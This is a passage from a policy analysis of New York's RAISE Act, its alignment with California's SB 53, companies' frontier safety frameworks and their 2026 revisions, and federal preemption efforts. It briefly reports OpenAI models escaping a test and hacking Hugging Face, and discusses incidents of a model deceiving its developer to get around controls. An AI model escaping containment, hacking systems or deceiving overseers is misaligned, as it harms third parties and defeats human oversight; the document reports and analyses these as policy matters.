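The bill did not reach Hochul's desk until December 9, according to Plural's *S 6953* (2025). A New York governor who dislikes part of a bill can sign it on the understanding that the legislature will pass a chapter amendment, a second bill that changes the first on agreed terms. *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025) describes this as signing only if lawmakers immediately make the requested changes.

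Hochul proposed replacing the entire text of the RAISE Act with language taken almost word for word from SB 53, according to City & State's *Hochul and legislative leaders play game of chicken with AI regulations* (2025). Her draft removed the release ban, gave companies 15 days to report an incident, and lowered the maximum penalty to $1 million, even for repeat offenders.

Bores and Gounardes had wanted California's law to be a minimum standard. Legislative leaders would not accept a straight copy of it, and City & State's sources thought a veto likely if Hochul did not change her position. One of Lapowsky's sources saw little difference between a veto and signing the rewrite, because the large developers already had to obey SB 53. A New York copy would mainly have let a second attorney general punish them.

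Hochul made concessions and signed the bill on December 19. The sponsors won back the 72-hour deadline, higher penalties for repeat violations, some stronger wording about safety plans, and a new state office to oversee the law, but not the release ban or the scope threshold based on computing costs. Gounardes called the result "the strongest law in the country", and Bores said it proved that a law could go further than SB 53, according to City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025).

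In a memorandum, Hochul complained that the bill would impose "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She described the agreed changes as "certain clarifications", including "standardized criteria" for frameworks, according to the firm's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

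The complaint has some merit. The June text required companies to have reasonable protections and appropriate safeguards, but did not specify what would count as either. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* also describes the old protocol as less prescriptive about governance and mitigation than the framework that replaced it.

But the replacement is more specific only about which subjects a company must cover in writing. It does not specify how safe a model has to be, and it removes the clauses that would have let a court decide. "Clarifications" is also an odd word for a bill that repeals and replaces the whole article.

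Because Hochul had signed the June text, it was formally law until the legislature amended it. It was due to take effect 90 days after her signature, on March 19, 2026. On March 27, she signed the amendment that postponed it. New York's ban on releasing unreasonably risky models therefore seems to have been in force, on paper, for about a week.

### The June text beside the amendment

Gounardes introduced the chapter amendment, S8828, on January 8, 2026. This table sets the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) beside the bill it replaced and SB 53:

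| Subject | New York, June 2025 | New York, as amended | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release of a model with unreasonable risk | Banned | No ban | No ban |
| Safety plan | "Reasonable protections" that "appropriately reduce" the risk | "Describes in detail how" the developer "handles" ten subjects | Describes how the developer "approaches" ten subjects |
| Capability thresholds | Not mentioned | Set by the developer | Set by the developer |
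| Companies with the main duties | Over $100 million spent on training compute | Over $500 million in annual revenue | Over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Harm | 100 people or $1 billion | More than 50 people or over $1 billion | More than 50 people or over $1 billion |
| Incident reports | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million |
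| Injunctions | Available | Not mentioned | Only in the whistleblower provisions |
| Effective date | 90 days after signing | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2026 |

The amendment does not require developers to include a warning in their safety plans, although City & State reported that this requirement would replace the release ban. The closest provision requires a large developer to publish a summary of its risk assessments with each new model, as in California. The attorney general cannot use the amended Act to stop a release, because the only remedy it gives the office is a civil penalty.

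New York now lets the developer set its own thresholds. Its clause, like California's, refers to "thresholds used by the large frontier developer" to determine whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. The two states' framework requirements are nearly identical, and the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* calls them identical, but the differences in wording affect how much a company has to reveal.

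Wiener took "in specific detail" out of SB 53 a week before the final votes, which makes it hard to argue that a California framework must be precise. New York's legislators put "in detail" back and replaced "approaches" with "handles", which is harder to satisfy with a statement of general philosophy. A company that wrote only that it sets thresholds in line with expert opinion would have a plausible defense in California but a poor one in New York. Developers will probably publish one framework for both states, so Californians may also benefit from New York's wording.

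But a threshold can be detailed without being sensible. The company with the $200 million model can describe its lax biological threshold in full detail. If it has the required revenue, tests its model against that threshold and follows the rest of its framework, releasing the model will be as lawful in New York as in California.

The amendment improved on the June text in one way. The old bill required a developer to "implement" its protocol, while the new one also requires it to "comply with" its framework and makes failure to do so a violation. If a company released a model that crossed the company's own threshold, the state would not need to argue about what was reasonable.

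The penalty would still be small. In California, that company might face three violations and a maximum penalty of $3 million. If a New York court also found three violations and treated two as repeats, the maximum there would be $7 million. Under the June text, it would have been $70 million.

As in California, the revenue test exempts startups that have raised billions and sold little. City & State adds that it would leave out companies in countries such as China that tend to have lower revenue. Lapowsky quotes a source as saying that Hochul's draft, which also dropped distillation, "just let China off the hook". That complaint overstates the effect of dropping distillation, given the gap in the original clause. But a low-revenue developer that spent $200 million training one model would have been fully covered in June and now is not.

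Still, the new test is broader for some developers. As computing gets cheaper, a company with very high revenue may be able to train a model with 10^26 operations for $60 million. The June text would have exempted that model, but the amended law covers it. Smaller frontier developers also have to report incidents and publish basic facts about their models, although, as in California, the main penalties apply only to large developers.

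### What New York kept

The 72-hour reporting deadline is the best-known difference from California's law. The 72 hours start when a developer determines that a critical safety incident has happened, or learns enough to reasonably believe one has. That gives the state a chance to respond while the incident is still going on, which a report two weeks later may not.

But New York adopted California's much shorter list of incidents. As in California, a developer has to report the theft of a model's weights or the loss of control of a model only if it results in death or bodily injury. The June text would probably have given a company three days to report the theft of its best model, even if nobody got hurt. A developer must also report harm from a catastrophic risk that materializes, even if the harm is only property damage. The only incident that must be reported without any harm is a model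 deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

New York also created an office in its Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers and has overseen their cybersecurity for almost a decade. Large developers must register with the office, renew every two years and share its running costs. Privately held developers must also name everyone who owns 5% or more of the company. No large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current registration, so the amended Act does contain a kind of ban, which developers avoid by registering and paying their share of the costs. The fine for failing to register is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year.

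Summaries of risks from internal use are due every three months, as in California. A large developer needs the office's agreement to follow a different schedule.

Unlike California's law, New York's Act does not protect whistleblowers. Neither state requires audits, so the office may learn that a company ignored its framework only if an employee reports it. Attorney General Letitia James publicized a whistleblower portal for tech workers in September 2026, according to *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026). The portal does not itself protect the workers who use it.

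### Whether the office can say what a framework must contain

Section 1429 lets the office adopt rules to implement the Act "as needed". The office may also consider new reporting or publication requirements that would help safety and transparency, such as providing information about what happened after an incident or sending frameworks to the office. By contrast, California's Department of Technology can only recommend that the legislature make changes. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, calls some of New York's provisions a "marked departure" from California's.

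The office could probably use this power to specify what "in detail" means. It might require each framework to state every threshold, the test for it, the score that counts as reaching it and the safeguards that follow. Such a rule would require only information and would implement a clause already in the Act. It would also restore most of what Wiener removed from SB 53 in September 2025.

The office probably can't require a stricter threshold, because the Act refers to thresholds "used by" the developer. Suppose the office required every developer to add safeguards once its model can guide a biology student through most of the steps to a pathogen. That rule would replace the developer's threshold with the state's, and a developer that sued would have a strong case. The office could argue that the rule serves the Act's purpose, since section 1429 mentions safety as well as transparency, but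 the sentence that mentions them concerns reporting and publication.

Gounardes seems to have thought the office needed more authority, or at least a requirement to act. On May 15, 2026, he introduced S10456, another New York State Senate bill titled *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). It would require the office to set minimum standards for frameworks by July 2028 "in order to prevent unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk". The bill is weak evidence of what the earlier law means, since it might only require the office to use a power it already has. If it passed, New York would have more control over the content of safety plans than the final version of SB 1047 would have given California, since that version only required developers to consider the state's guidance.

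The office, now called Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust, or DIGIT, has had little time to use these powers. Hochul announced its first full-time hire, the technology lawyer Marc Gilman, on September 21, 2026. At the same event she raised the possibility of safeguards such as a "kill switch", according to Spangler. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut their models down. DIGIT could ask New York's developers to disclose whether they can shut down theirs, but requiring them to have that ability would probably take another law.

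By mid-November DIGIT had opened registration and James had announced an AI unit to enforce the Act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). A "RAISE Act 2.0" proposal already circulating would require independent audits by state-licensed auditors, give regulators more authority to examine how companies develop models, and possibly limit the computing power they use, according to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight, according to safety expert* (2026).

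### Why New York followed California

The technology industry says New York moved to California's model because companies need one set of rules. Julie Samuels, who runs the industry group Tech:NYC, told City & State before the signing that if New York matched California, "we've just created a national standard". Afterwards, Tech:NYC (2025) praised the deal for reducing "patchwork policy".

This explains the amendment's wording well. The amendment copies even SB 53's finding that collective safety depends partly on developers "taking due care", which lobbyists are unlikely to have asked for. It is less convincing as a reason to drop the release ban. A company can obey both a strict law in New York and a looser one in California, because nothing in SB 53 requires anyone to release a dangerous model. Developers would probably have followed New York's ban everywhere, since few would keep a product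 out of the state. That would also have produced a uniform standard, so the industry's real objection was to which state would set it.

The sponsors blamed lobbying. Gounardes told City & State that technology and venture capital firms were trying "to literally write their own AI safety laws for us". A group backed by Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm that fought SB 1047, spent more than $300,000 opposing AI regulation in New York in 2025, according to Lapowsky. In the week of the rewrite, a super PAC funded by the firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, released an ad attacking Bores, who was running for Congress. One person who had seen Hochul's draft guessed that the super PAC had "scared her", since she faced reelection in 2026. Dayen, the executive editor of *The American Prospect*, reported that Tech:NYC and the investor Ron Conway, an opponent of the bill, had recently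 held fundraisers for her.

Hochul's spokesperson answered that donations have "no impact on government decisions". The bill's supporters had also raised money for her, including $250,000 at a fundraiser held by Bores. Lapowsky's sources also said that Tech:NYC had preferred some of the RAISE Act's language to SB 53's, and that Hochul's draft went further than the group had asked. If Hochul had simply been doing what Tech:NYC wanted, she would have kept the language it preferred.

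Hochul's concessions are more revealing than who paid for which dinner. She gave way on deadlines, wording, repeat penalties and oversight, all of which companies could accept. She held firm on the release ban and the revenue test, which decided whether a company could sell its model and whether the law's main duties applied to it. One would expect this if industry pressure mattered, but also if she sincerely thought "unreasonable risk" was too vague to enforce. No public evidence settles which it was.

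Federal pressure probably mattered less. President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws on December 11, two days after Hochul sent her draft. She did know the order was coming, because Trump had announced it that week, and matching laws are harder to attack as a patchwork. But she presented her signature as defiance, writing on X that the federal government "doesn't care about protecting you from the harms of AI". Copying California also offered little protection. Davis Wright Tremaine warned that both states' laws could be "prime targets" for a federal challenge, and in September 2026 a White House official was still complaining to Spangler about "a patchwork of conflicting state laws".

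## 2026: the first year of developer-defined thresholds in law

When SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, the largest AI companies already had voluntary safety frameworks. Anthropic and OpenAI each kept their voluntary framework and wrote a second document to comply with the law. xAI, Meta and Google DeepMind revised their existing frameworks.

### A legal framework beside a voluntary one

On December 19, 2025, Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework, becoming the first major company to explain how it would comply with SB 53, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). The framework sorts models into tiers for cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, and sabotage or loss of control. Anthropic said its older Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary and describe best practices, even where those went beyond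 the law or differed from it.

OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* on May 28, 2026, almost five months after the law took effect. It also serves as OpenAI's public summary under the European Union's code of practice for AI models. OpenAI (2026) still calls its voluntary Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

The split matters because SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with its frontier AI framework, and each company has now named which document is that framework. Breaking a promise that appears only in the voluntary policy would not by itself violate that duty, though a company that falsely claimed to be following the policy could still violate the ban on misleading statements. OpenAI's remark that the two documents "together describe OpenAI's practices" seems a weak basis for arguing that the duty also covers its voluntary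 policy, because OpenAI has specified which document is its framework under California law.

Different definitions of "catastrophic risk" are also an innocent reason for having two documents. In its voluntary policy, Anthropic uses the term for dangers such as human extinction or the destabilization of global systems. SB 53's definition also covers much smaller disasters, and Anthropic notes in the policy that it deals with that definition elsewhere.

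### Thresholds for biological weapons

OpenAI's legal framework has three tiers for these weapons. A model in the lowest tier offers little more than a search engine, or gives experts minor help, so the framework has two thresholds that matter. Anthropic's voluntary policy also has two thresholds.

| | OpenAI's legal framework, May 2026 | Anthropic's voluntary policy, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Lower threshold | Gives people with a basic relevant technical background enough help to create a known biological or chemical threat | Significantly helps people with, say, an undergraduate science degree to make or obtain, and deploy, a weapon that could do catastrophic damage |
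| Higher threshold | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or uses tools to complete the whole engineering or synthesis cycle without a human | Replaces scarce specialists, so that a well-funded team could design and deploy a new weapon with consequences like those of COVID-19 or worse |
| Point of comparison | For the lower threshold, the tools available in 2021 | For the higher threshold, the best AI models of 2023 |
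| Evidence of a crossing | Proxy tests with preset scores, then evidence such as expert testing, then a "holistic judgment" | No specific tests named in advance |
| What follows | "Appropriate" safeguards; no deployment if the remaining risk is above an acceptable level | Lower: filters, access controls, bug bounties and security controls. Higher: protections at least as strong, covering more uses |

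OpenAI's and Anthropic's lower thresholds are similar, since both concern a person with some scientific training and a weapon that already exists. OpenAI's is closer to SB 53's definition of harm, because a known pathogen could kill 60 people without causing what Anthropic would call a catastrophe.

Both companies' thresholds are also much stricter than the one in the example of the $200 million model. Anthropic's requires only significant help, so the model would probably have crossed it by getting biology students through most of the steps. OpenAI could argue that the step the model failed kept it below the threshold, but the company writes that it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out. Neither company adopted the lax threshold, though SB 53 would probably have allowed it.

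OpenAI compares each new model with a fixed baseline, the tools of 2021, which is a useful precaution. If it compared each model with the chatbots already on sale, every release would add only a little, and models might never cross the threshold.

OpenAI and Anthropic define their higher thresholds differently. OpenAI considers whether the model lets someone who is already an expert create something new, while Anthropic considers whether it can make up for the lack of a world-leading specialist on a team of capable people.

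The largest difference is in what happens after a model crosses a threshold. OpenAI's legal framework does not assign particular safeguards to any biological tier, and OpenAI decides what level of remaining risk is acceptable. As a result, the attorney general would find it hard to prove that the company had left out a promised safeguard. Anthropic names its protections in its voluntary policy, which SB 53 does not directly enforce.

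Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, published in April 2026, starts with catastrophic outcomes in three areas, one of them chemical and biological, and derives its thresholds from those outcomes. The version it replaced had three risk levels, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025). A model was "high" risk if it provided significant help toward a catastrophic scenario, and "critical" if it could uniquely enable a complete one. xAI had a numerical threshold for biological and chemical risks in 2025. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels and expects them to evolve.

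The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that companies use similar methods but differ in how they define tiers, how often they test, and how much margin they leave between a test result and a threshold. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) calls companies' thresholds ad hoc and thinly justified, and proposes common ones for cyberattacks, biology and automated AI research.

### Revisions in 2026

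SB 53 lets a company change its thresholds if it publishes the new framework and a justification within 30 days. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) compared successive versions of seven developers' frameworks, one commitment at a time, and checked whether a reader could learn what had changed from each company's own announcement or changelog.

Of 306 changes to existing commitments, 75% weakened, removed or relocated the commitment. Companies gave some explanation for eight of the revisions. In those eight, readers could not fully identify 64% of the changes from the explanation, although the company had named the general subject for about half of these. That share rose from 60% before SB 53 took effect to 67% afterwards, but with only three revisions before and five after, the rise is weak evidence of a change. Companies were less open about weakening commitments than about strengthening them.

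These figures are rough. AI models did much of the coding, and only Zhu checked it by hand. The models often disagreed about whether a company had announced a change fully or only in part. Most of the revisions also predate the law or concern voluntary policies. The finding that most changes were weakenings is more reliable, because it held up when different models repeated part of the work.

Anthropic made the largest change to a voluntary policy on February 24, 2026. It had promised to pause training if a model needed stronger security than the company had in place, whatever its competitors did. It now commits to delay only in certain situations, such as when it has a clear lead or when all its competitors have strong safety measures. Anthropic argued that a careful company that paused alone would let the least careful companies set the pace. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, researchers at the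 think tank GovAI thought it better to admit such limits than to keep promises the company would not follow, but worried that competitors would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

Anthropic's legal framework went through four versions between December 2025 and July 2026. Zhu reproduces the changelog, which is a good test of how much explanation SB 53's justification requirement produces. In March, Anthropic revised its tiers in every risk category "to better align with our evolving threat models and capability assessments". In June, it revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons "to better track the threat model of concern". These explanations would probably satisfy the law, but a reader can't tell from them whether the thresholds went up or down. Anthropic had removed the three earlier versions from its website by the time Zhu looked for them.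 For the biological threshold, readers can consult a marked-up copy of a similar change that Anthropic made to its voluntary policy in May.

Anthropic explained its threshold for automated AI research much better. In early February, Anthropic (2026) reported that it was becoming "increasingly difficult" to rule out that its models had crossed the version then in force. The rewrite later that month introduced a new test, whether AI had doubled the pace of progress. In April, the company clarified that this meant doubling the overall progress of AI capabilities, not just researchers' productivity. In July, it added that a model would not cross the threshold if progress were steady or slowing, even if it would have been far slower without AI.

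In both clarifications, Anthropic chose the reading that makes the threshold harder to meet. It explained that the threshold is meant to detect the start of runaway self-improvement and has been hard to put into practice. That explanation is plausible, but critics of SB 53 had warned that a company could redefine a threshold as its models approached it, and the law allows this. Anthropic added the July change to its legal framework sixteen days later.

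Meta changed its rule for high-risk models from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations", and listed the change openly. The change is less serious than it sounds, because the old rule already required Meta to reduce the risk to moderate, and the new one forbids external deployment unless there is strong evidence that the safeguards can withstand attack. Meta calls the new framework "more rigorous" in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). Zhu's count of 57 additions, 13 strengthened commitments and 11 weakened ones gives this some support. Google DeepMind's April revision also strengthened more commitments than it weakened.

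Microsoft's February revision of its framework shows how a legal minimum can lead a company to weaken its commitments. Microsoft had promised to discuss improvements to the framework every six months, and now promises to do so at least every twelve. In its changelog, it gave "regulatory obligations" as the reason. SB 53 and the European code both require a yearly review.

xAI explained nothing. Its revision of June 30, 2026 weakened, removed or relocated 24 commitments and strengthened 10. xAI had previously required its models to lie less than half the time on a particular honesty test, and it replaced that limit with general criteria for acceptable risk. Zhu found no changelog, announcement or other account of the revision.

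If xAI meets SB 53's revenue test, it had to publish a justification by July 30, since dropping a numerical limit seems clearly material. Unless Zhu missed a statement, xAI seems to have broken the law. Reaching that conclusion doesn't require judging whether its new thresholds are good.

Zhu proposes requiring companies to list every material change and say whether it tightens or loosens the framework. A marked-up copy would provide most of this information with almost no extra work, and Anthropic already publishes one for most revisions of its voluntary policy.

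### Alleged breaches and an incident outside the law

Within six weeks of the law taking effect, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework. The complaint concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI CEO Sam Altman described as the company's first to reach "high" risk for cybersecurity. OpenAI told Fortune that it was "confident in our compliance" with SB 53.

The same complaint would be harder to make now. It concerned the Preparedness Framework, but since May OpenAI has had a separate document for complying with the law, and that document contains fewer specific commitments that the company could violate.

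In a more serious event, OpenAI's models escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026). *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that SB 53 did not cover the hack and that Senator Wiener considered this a mistake. The likely reason for the gap is that SB 53 counts loss of control of a model as a critical safety incident only if someone dies or is injured. SB 1047 had a broader definition and would probably have required a report within 72 hours.

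Chen (2026), in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, reported on August 22 that OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, now wanted the law amended "to expand safeguards". The legislature's two-year session ended on August 31, so the request came too late to have much effect in 2026.

Attorney General Rob Bonta had legal tools besides SB 53. At the end of September, he said his team was "looking very closely" at OpenAI and Anthropic (Cheng, 2026, *Rob Bonta*). His office had already subpoenaed OpenAI, and in November it sued the company for public nuisance.

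### Illinois adds an auditor

In July 2026, Illinois became the third state with a frontier AI law when its governor signed SB 315. The law is the first in any state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

SB 1047's auditors would have judged whether a company's plan was good enough, while those in the July 2025 draft of SB 53 would mainly have checked whether the company had followed it. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the California, New York and Illinois laws together as being about transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. This suggests that Illinois's audits will be closer to those in the SB 53 draft, with auditors checking developers against their own frameworks.

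Such an audit would still be valuable, because an auditor could examine test records that the public never sees and check whether a promised safeguard was in place on the day of release. But the auditor could not fail the company with the $200 million model for choosing a lax threshold. As Zhu points out, an auditor who works only from the current framework also accepts every earlier weakening of it as the baseline.

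### Federal efforts to override the states

In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order could not repeal those laws, so SB 53 remains in force unless a court blocks it or Congress overrides it.

In early June 2026, another executive order addressed AI innovation and security, and within days Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released a bipartisan draft of the Great American AI Act, according to the Institute for Security and Technology. On June 2, OpenAI published its own plan to write California's, New York's and Illinois's laws into federal law, which it called "reverse federalism". If Congress copied those laws closely, developers across the country would set their own thresholds.

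In the same month, Anthropic (2026) made a stronger proposal that would require developers to test for a defined set of catastrophic risks, show how they had reduced them, and answer to a federal agency "with the authority to act on the results". In 2024, Anthropic had opposed letting a new California agency enforce the content of safety plans before any harm occurred. Part of the difference may be that it trusts a federal agency more than a state one. But Anthropic's voluntary policy now also says that outside bodies should probably decide whether a developer's argument for safety is adequate, which is close to the judgment that SB 53 leaves to developers.

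The record in the states suggests Congress will find the weaker version easier to pass. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a survey of bills up to June 2026 by the think tank CSIS, found that the most demanding bills had failed, while modest ones that mirrored what companies already did had become law.

The federal government was still grappling with the question as of November 10, according to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer. The report expressed hope that California's experience would provide evidence for a national policy.

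### The first state reports

California will start publishing some of that evidence in 2027. From January 1, SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to report each year on the critical safety incidents it has reviewed, and the attorney general to report on what whistleblowers have disclosed. Both reports will contain only anonymized and aggregated information.

They could show how many incidents developers reported and whether employees are using the new channels. They are unlikely to show which company was involved or whether a model had crossed its developer's threshold. A low number of incidents would be weak evidence of safety, because an event like the Hugging Face hack may not count as an incident. Ziosi and colleagues want California to make sure the government hears about enough serious incidents. One of them, Michael Chen, has since joined the office that receives the reports.

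The Department of Technology's first recommendations on updating the law's scope are also due by January 1. The department does not have to assess the thresholds that companies put in their frameworks.
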